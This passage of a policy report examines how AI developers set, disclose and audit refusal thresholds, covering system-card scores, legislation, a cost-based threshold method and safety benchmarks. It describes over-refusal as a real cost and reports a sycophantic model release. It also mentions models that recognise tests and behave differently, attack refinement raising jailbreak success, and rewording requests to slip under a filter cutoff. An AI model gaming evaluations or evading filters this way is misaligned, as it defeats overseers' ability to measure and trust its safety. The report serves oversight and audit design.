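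OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in each category, but for two categories it can be estimated from the scores. All six extremism scores in the August table are 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which would match three, four or five failures in 53 conversations. The hate scores fit a set of 57. If the extremism set does contain 53 conversations, the fall in score from 0.943 for the June model to 0.906 for GPT-5.6 Sol represents two more failures. OpenAI is justified in calling that difference insignificant, but a test this small would also usually miss a real doubling of the failure rate.

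### What the cards leave out

None of these cards appears to give A/B test results, a retention target or the name of the person who approves refusal thresholds. OpenAI mentions its live tests but publishes no figures from them. Without these records, an outsider can sometimes see that refusals changed but can't tell whether usage was part of the reason.

The role of user signals in training is also unclear. OpenAI discloses that its training data includes information from users, but it doesn't disclose how much weight it gives user approval, whereas Meta's researchers did when they trained on heart reactions. xAI's privacy policy allows it to use thumbs ratings to improve its service. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, concludes that the policy doesn't directly explain how usage data enters training.

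OpenAI sometimes discloses that it has moved a refusal threshold. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI explains that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became easier to jailbreak. The change was presumably towards more refusals, and OpenAI gave safety as the reason. A similar disclosure for a loosened threshold, with the reason and the effect on both types of error, would answer much of the question about motive.

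Changing refusal thresholds also complicate outside testing. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk, and another safeguard combines safety signals across conversations. The model could therefore refuse a prompt from one person and answer the same prompt from another. A researcher who sends hundreds of suspicious prompts might well get flagged, and would then be testing a stricter system than most people use.

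### What developers tell their models about refusing

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both treat refusal as having drawbacks. The Model Spec has a February 2025 rule against unnecessary refusals. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic says being unhelpful usually has a downside, even when it is justified, and treats excessive caution as a risk alongside doing harm. Anthropic also warns Claude against citing unlikely harms, adding needless caveats and assuming bad intent on little evidence.

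Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the best response for the whole group. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. The reasoning is the same as in the inequality used above for vetted customers, with the harm set extremely high. Under this reasoning, many mistaken refusals are acceptable on a few subjects, but on most others a mistaken refusal is a real loss.

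OpenAI also forbids its assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic says Claude's commercial success supports the company's research and influence, but it doesn't want Claude to value that success for its own sake, or to hold people's attention in ways they would regret.

These instructions concern how the model should reason in a conversation. They don't bind the managers who choose its training rewards or decide which version to release. OpenAI released HH, for example, despite the Model Spec's guidance against sycophancy.

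### Laws on everyday harm

Regulators and legislatures can require companies to disclose information they don't publish voluntarily. Only some of the measures below cover how chatbots respond to ordinary requests.

| Measure | Date | Subject | Does it reach refusal thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission orders | September 2025 | Companion chatbots | It can demand records but sets no threshold |
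| California SB 243 | In force January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Partly, on self-harm and on sexual content for minors |
| California SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Only through the developer's own safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | As for SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Audits of AI developers | Depends on what auditors must check |
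| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Documentation and systemic risk | Indirectly |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls and audits | No binding requirement |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from user engagement, approve chatbot characters, and test for harm before and after release. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

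This measure comes closest of those in the table to addressing motive. The commission could obtain evidence that outsiders can't, such as a planning document linking a looser refusal rule to retention. But the law restricts its publication of confidential commercial information, which would probably include retention targets. The orders also left out Anthropic, whose products are less focused on companionship.

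California's SB 243 prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot in the state unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. They must also publish the protocol. For users they know to be minors, they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and provide a reminder every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

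The law requires a protocol but sets no maximum error rate. A company might therefore comply even if its failures tripled, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in long simulated conversations about self-harm. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number rises both when more users are in crisis and when a chatbot handles them better, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's count of referrals in the Raine case.

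OpenAI voluntarily publishes safety scores that California doesn't require companies to disclose. In August it began publishing separate scores for users under 18, and its score on difficult conversations about eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that clause before they passed the bill. The clause would have addressed the commercial motive more directly than anything in the final law, though courts would have had to decide when a friendly follow-up question counts as encouraging engagement.

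It is also unclear how far the law covers general chatbots. The law applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. It probably covers ChatGPT, since many people use ChatGPT as a companion, but a company could argue otherwise.

### Laws on catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and avoid materially false statements about either. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

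SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model helping with biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. A developer's framework has to describe the levels of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, but not the level of suspicion at which it refuses a request. A company that relies on a bioweapons filter in its framework, as Anthropic might, would risk making a false statement if it secretly switched the filter off, but it could probably move the filter's cutoff by a few points without breaking any rule.

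New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Illinois' SB 315 adds a requirement for annual audits starting in 2028, whereas California only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. An audit limited to catastrophic risk would cover a bioweapons filter but not ChatGPT's replies about sex or self-harm.

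The EU AI Act requires more documentation of training than any of the American laws. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise for. This documentation could plausibly include a reward for user approval and its weight. Providers must give it to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it.

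Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models names four: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation is the closest the code comes to covering a chatbot trained to hold people's attention, though it concerns manipulation on a large scale. Providers that break the law can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

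In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No company seems to have named the body that approves its refusal thresholds. A board committee could approve them, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't require that.

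### The harms in between

SB 243 covers self-harm and some sexual content for minors, and the catastrophic-risk laws cover disasters. Most of the categories in OpenAI's safety tables fall under neither. If a model became twice as willing to help adults with fraud, stalking or an assault on one person, these laws would not normally require its developer to tell anyone. A million small frauds could together cost more than $1 billion without counting as a single incident. The public could learn that GPT-5.5 Instant's unsafe replies about gore had more than doubled because OpenAI chose to include the score in a later card.

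Older laws do apply here. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about its product's safety, and people who are harmed can sue, as the Raine family did. A lawsuit may produce better evidence of motive than any system card, because lawyers can demand internal messages and question the people who wrote them. But a family or the state has to sue first, usually after someone has been hurt, and a settlement or sealed transcript can keep the evidence from the public.

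## How a refusal threshold could be set and audited

A developer could record how it sets its refusal threshold and let outsiders check the records, which would produce much of this evidence before anyone gets hurt. Researchers have proposed several of the necessary steps, and testing organisations already carry out a few, but no developer appears to have adopted them all. The procedure below, which combines these steps, is this report's suggestion and not a published standard. The costs and ceilings in the examples are invented.

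### Writing the policy first

The developer starts with a dated policy that states, for each category, which requests the system should answer, answer in part or decline. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an essay on Substack, argues that measuring the quality of refusals requires a documented rule for what each test case requires. If the developer writes the rule after seeing the results, it can always decide that an awkward reply was acceptable.

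The essay also recommends grading both whether the model refused and what its reply enabled, withheld, explained and redirected. This suits models trained on safe completions, which seldom refuse outright but can still provide dangerous information.

### Putting a cost on each error

The developer then assigns a cost to each error in each category. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C*_harm the cost of answering a harmful request and *C*_over the cost of refusing a harmless one. Rearranging the inequality used above for Anthropic's vetted customers shows that refusing is cheaper when

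*p* > *C*_over / (*C*_over + *C*_harm)

In the table, one unit is the cost of mildly annoying one user.

| Category | *C*_over | *C*_harm | Refuse when *p* exceeds | After adding 1 unit of lost revenue to *C*_over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting jokes | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% |
| Fraud | 1 | 99 | 1% | 2% |
| Doses of medicine | 10 | 990 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Nerve agents | 1 | 999,999 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

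The last column shows the thresholds if the developer also counts some lost revenue for each mistaken refusal. The threshold for fraud doubles, so the system now answers requests that have a 1.5% chance of being harmful. The threshold for medicine barely moves, because the harm of leaving a worried patient without an answer was already large. Counting lost revenue has the largest proportional effect where a mistaken refusal does the user little harm.

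Including revenue partly counts customers' losses twice. Customers who leave have usually lost something themselves, which is a reason to count revenue, but *C*_over already includes that loss. The developer also keeps the revenue, while other people suffer most of the harm from a harmful answer. A company that counted only its own legal bills and bad publicity would use a smaller *C*_harm and refuse even less. If a developer does include revenue, it should record the amount separately so that an auditor can calculate what the threshold would have been without it.

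A language model has no explicit *p*, but the developer can still compare whole systems by weighing how bad each type of error is. In the example at the start, System B answered 500 more harmful requests than System A and refused 14,925 fewer harmless ones. B is the better choice if a harmful answer is less than about 30 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Adding one unit of lost revenue to each mistaken refusal raises that figure to about 60. A developer that put the ratio at 40 would choose A before counting revenue and B afterwards.

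These estimates of harm are guesses, and errors in them matter. If helping with fraud does ten times more harm than assumed, the right threshold is about ten times lower. But a developer that chooses between A and B implies a ratio between the harms even if it never writes one down, and outsiders can dispute that ratio only if the developer discloses it.

The rule also works only if *p* is a real probability, meaning that about one in 100 requests scored at 1% are harmful. Raw classifier scores often aren't calibrated this way, and the same score can mean different things in different models. *RISA* (2026), which tests a method of calibrating refusals, reports that raising the refusal threshold slightly reduced over-refusal but could also weaken protection against harmful prompts. It concludes that one hand-picked threshold can't replace one calibrated for each model. A developer would therefore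 have to recalibrate at every release, even if its policy and costs stayed the same.

### A ceiling on harmful answers

Because the severity and probability of errors are uncertain, the developer should also set a ceiling on harmful compliance in each category before anyone starts improving helpfulness. It then picks the candidate with the fewest mistaken refusals among those that stay below the ceiling.

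Some researchers work in the opposite order. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making models refuse selectively, considers a method deployable only if it refuses at most 10% of harmless prompts, then compares how many harmful prompts each method refuses. Anthropic's early limits on extra refusals from its classifiers were similar. The order can determine which model ships, as in this made-up choice between two candidates.

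| | Current model | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fraud requests answered | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Change in users returning daily | n/a | +0.1% | +0.6% |

A 1% limit on harmful answers rules out Candidate 2, while a 3% limit on mistaken refusals rules out Candidate 1. Candidate 1 would also lose if the two were compared by how many users return.

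A ceiling alone would let harmful compliance rise gradually over several releases until it reached the limit. The developer therefore also needs to limit the increase from one version to the next to a stated margin. If no candidate meets both conditions, the developer can keep the current model or add a filter.

A strict ceiling could force a developer to refuse thousands of harmless requests to stop a handful of minor harms. In that case the developer should raise the ceiling, but it should record the policy change with a date and a reason, and make it before knowing which candidate model would benefit.

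### What to record at each release

The record consists mainly of both error rates for each category. Hasan and Biswas recommend reporting the two together and separating the results by demographic group, since an average can hide poor protection for a particular group.

To make the rates comparable, the developer keeps a private set of test prompts fixed across versions and runs the old and new models on it at the same time, with the same grader. GPT-5.3 Instant's scores from March and August 2026 show how much a model's scores can change without these controls.

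*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) offers a possible design for the test set. The set has 300 requests on ten topics, graded into five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request also has two paraphrases, making 900 prompts. A third of the requests are borderline, where a small change in the threshold is most likely to matter. But there are only ten borderline requests per topic, too few to measure a change in any single topic.

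The developer logs policy changes separately and, after each one, grades the same replies under both the old and the new policy. It can then check for any weakening of refusals by comparing the two models under the old policy. To find how much of the improvement came from rewriting the rules, it compares one model's results under the two policies.

The record should also list the candidates the developer considered, how each performed with users, and whether the developer chose between them based on approval ratings or retention. If OpenAI had kept such a record for HH, someone would have had to write down before the launch that the company had put user metrics ahead of the testers' doubts. A company could give a false reason, but an auditor could check the dated entry against internal messages from the same week.

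Finally, named safety staff should be able to veto a release. Executives who overrule them should have to sign a written explanation that goes to the board and the auditor. This would be harder to ignore than a complaint on Slack. The protection is still weak because the staff depend on the company for their jobs. If they never use the veto, every release may have been safe, or they may have been afraid to object.

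### How many conversations a test needs

To avoid missing a real loss of safety, the developer should work out how large its test must be before running it. By convention, a test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a chosen size. If the rate of unsafe replies goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

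*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, the values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

| Rise in unsafe replies | Needed per version |
|---|---|
| 7.4% to 13.4% | About 400 prompts |
| 5.7% to 11.4% | About 375 prompts |
| 0.10% to 0.15% | About 78,000 conversations |

The first row is GPT-5.3 Instant's change on sexual content. The second is a doubling of the failure rate in OpenAI's extremism scores, which seem to represent three failures in 53 conversations. Any large developer could afford tests of this size in every category.

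Running both versions on identical prompts can further reduce the number of prompts needed, because only the prompts on which they differ carry information about the change. If the new model did worse on 7% of prompts and better on 1%, about 170 prompts would be enough to detect the six-point rise. Testing many categories raises the number again. With eight independent categories and no real change, there is a 34% chance that at least one will look significant. Correcting for this raises the 400 to about 650.

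A better rule would require the developer to show that any rise is smaller than the stated margin, as drug companies do when they claim that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. A small test would then fail, whereas under the usual rule it favours the developer because it probably won't detect a rise. Showing that a rate of 7.4% has risen by less than two points would take about 2,700 prompts per version.

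Live traffic is harder, as the third row shows, because serious failures are rare there. A sample of 78,000 conversations would contain about 78 of them before the change and 117 after it. To get the same precision for a subject that comes up in one conversation in 1,000, the developer has to search about 78 million conversations. ChatGPT has that much traffic, but a small company may not.

### What outside testers already do

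MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate, one of the most developed third-party tests. It covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy. According to MLCommons, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) scores a system by the share of its replies that break the test's rules, as judged jointly by several models. The grade depends on how that score compares with a reference, the worse score of the two best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference is 2%, a system earns "Very Good" at 1% or less, "Good" between 1% and 3%, and "Poor" at 6% or more. "Excellent" requires 0.1% or less, whatever the reference.

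These grades are too coarse to show erosion. In this example, a model could go from 1.1% to 2.9% and remain "Good". It could also lose a grade without changing if the small open models improved. The underlying percentages would be much more useful for comparing versions.

Any audit should include two of MLCommons' rules. A developer that advertises a result must offer the same system that MLCommons tested, with the same weights, system prompt and refusal mechanisms. The developer also may not tune a system to refuse questions on the test's topics. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban. The first rule is particularly valuable because system prompts are easy to change.

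AILuminate's main omission is that it doesn't measure over-refusal. Its grades count only replies that break the rules, so a system that refused everything would presumably be graded "Excellent". The ban on tuning forbids one way of exploiting this, but excessive caution that arose without such tuning wouldn't show up in the score. MLCommons could measure over-refusal by pairing each private prompt with a similar but harmless one, as XSTest does.

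AILuminate also tests only single exchanges, not the long conversations in which ChatGPT's safeguards weakened. Its prompts are fixed, so they don't adapt as a determined attacker would. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the testing company PRISM Eval raised its attack success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of refinement. MLCommons' own *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* advises against relying on the test alone.

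Outside tests of over-refusal exist too, though some are very small. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, has 141 biology prompts in sets of three. The prompts in each set share the same framing and differ only in whether the research is benign, borderline or dual-use. In May 2026, refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. Another 15 prompts should be refused by every model, but three models failed to refuse even these. With 15 prompts, a single mistake changes a model's score by almost seven points.

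OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, is far larger, but the public sample of its results that Stanford hosts has only 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts per model. By the formula above, 150 prompts could reliably detect a rise in the rate of unsafe replies from 7.4% only if it reached about 18%.

### Rewording, grading errors and leaked tests

A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, so its score on a refusal test depends partly on how the testers phrase the requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* tests this with about 10,000 prompts, made by rewriting each of 2,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts in five ways. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them. The researchers then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered, and scored how inconsistent the refusal was with those answers.

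About 204 of Mistral's refusals (40.88%) had a severe clash, compared with about two of Qwen's (0.40%). So two models with the same over-refusal rate can differ greatly in how consistently they refuse. The clash measure combines changes in a model's word representations, word probabilities and uncertainty. It doesn't measure the share of prompts whose answer flips when someone rewords them.

The cutoff also partly explains the hundredfold gap. Mistral's average clash score was 0.737 and Qwen's was 0.670, and the researchers set the threshold for a severe clash at 0.75, just above Mistral's average. They identified refusals by searching for words such as "sorry", which is error-prone. Uppaal and colleagues provide more direct evidence that wording matters. For a quarter of their dual-use prompts, the safety of the replies depended on how the prompt was worded.

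A tester can try every request in several wordings and report both the average result and the share of requests that fail in at least one wording. But rewording a request adds less information than adding a new one. If results for different wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, then 400 prompts made from 80 requests in five wordings each give only about as much information as 133 unrelated prompts.

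Automated graders also make mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues tuned AILuminate's graders to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, so the graders wrongly flag many safe ones. The resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. Hasan and Biswas used two automated judges that barely agreed on harmful compliance, and had one author check 50 of the disagreements by hand. They report that the author agreed with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41, but those counts could total no more than 50 if the judges gave different verdicts each time.

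These errors are most damaging when real failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches every unsafe reply but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In 78,000 conversations, it would flag about 780 safe replies along with the 78 unsafe ones. Detecting the same rise from the flags alone would take about 710,000 conversations per version. If people reviewed the roughly 860 flagged replies, the original 78,000 conversations would be enough. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged replies, because real graders miss some failures.

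Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and improve their scores without making the model any safer. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, hidden prompts help prevent this. But testing a model through a company's API sends the company every prompt, so the prompts don't stay hidden. Ghosh and colleagues list this exposure among the ways a benchmark can fail. Replacing some of the prompts each year would limit the damage, provided the tester runs the old and new models on both the old and new prompts.

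Even a secret test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. That is a strong reason to check live traffic as well, even though this requires a large sample.

### Keeping secrets from abusers and users' chats private

Publishing thresholds could help people evade them. Someone who knows the exact cutoff of a bioweapons filter, and can see or estimate its scores, can reword a request until it scores just below the cutoff. The public doesn't need the cutoff, so the developer can publish its ceilings, its error rates and the direction of each change, and show the cutoff and the test prompts only to the auditor. MLCommons similarly keeps the models in its grader secret so that nobody can use them as a filter to get a perfect score.

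An abuser can still use error rates by category to see which model is weakest on a subject. But OpenAI has published such rates with its releases for years, and an abuser can learn much the same by trying a few prompts. For the most dangerous subjects, where even that information might help an abuser, the developer could give the detailed figures only to the auditor.

Privacy is the harder problem, because outsiders can't simply read 78,000 people's conversations. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to build AILuminate from real users' prompts. An auditor could instead supply grading software for the developer to run on a random sample, with only the counts reported back. Trained reviewers would then read the flagged conversations, about 1% of the sample in the example above, with names and other identifying details removed.

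The auditor would have to verify that the sample was random, which requires access to the company's systems. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. That access could also let evaluators inspect the policy log, the list of rejected candidates and any vetoes, none of which a test like AILuminate can examine. The auditor still couldn't see conversations that the company doesn't retain, including those of business customers who have negotiated zero retention, but should at least report what share of traffic they make up.
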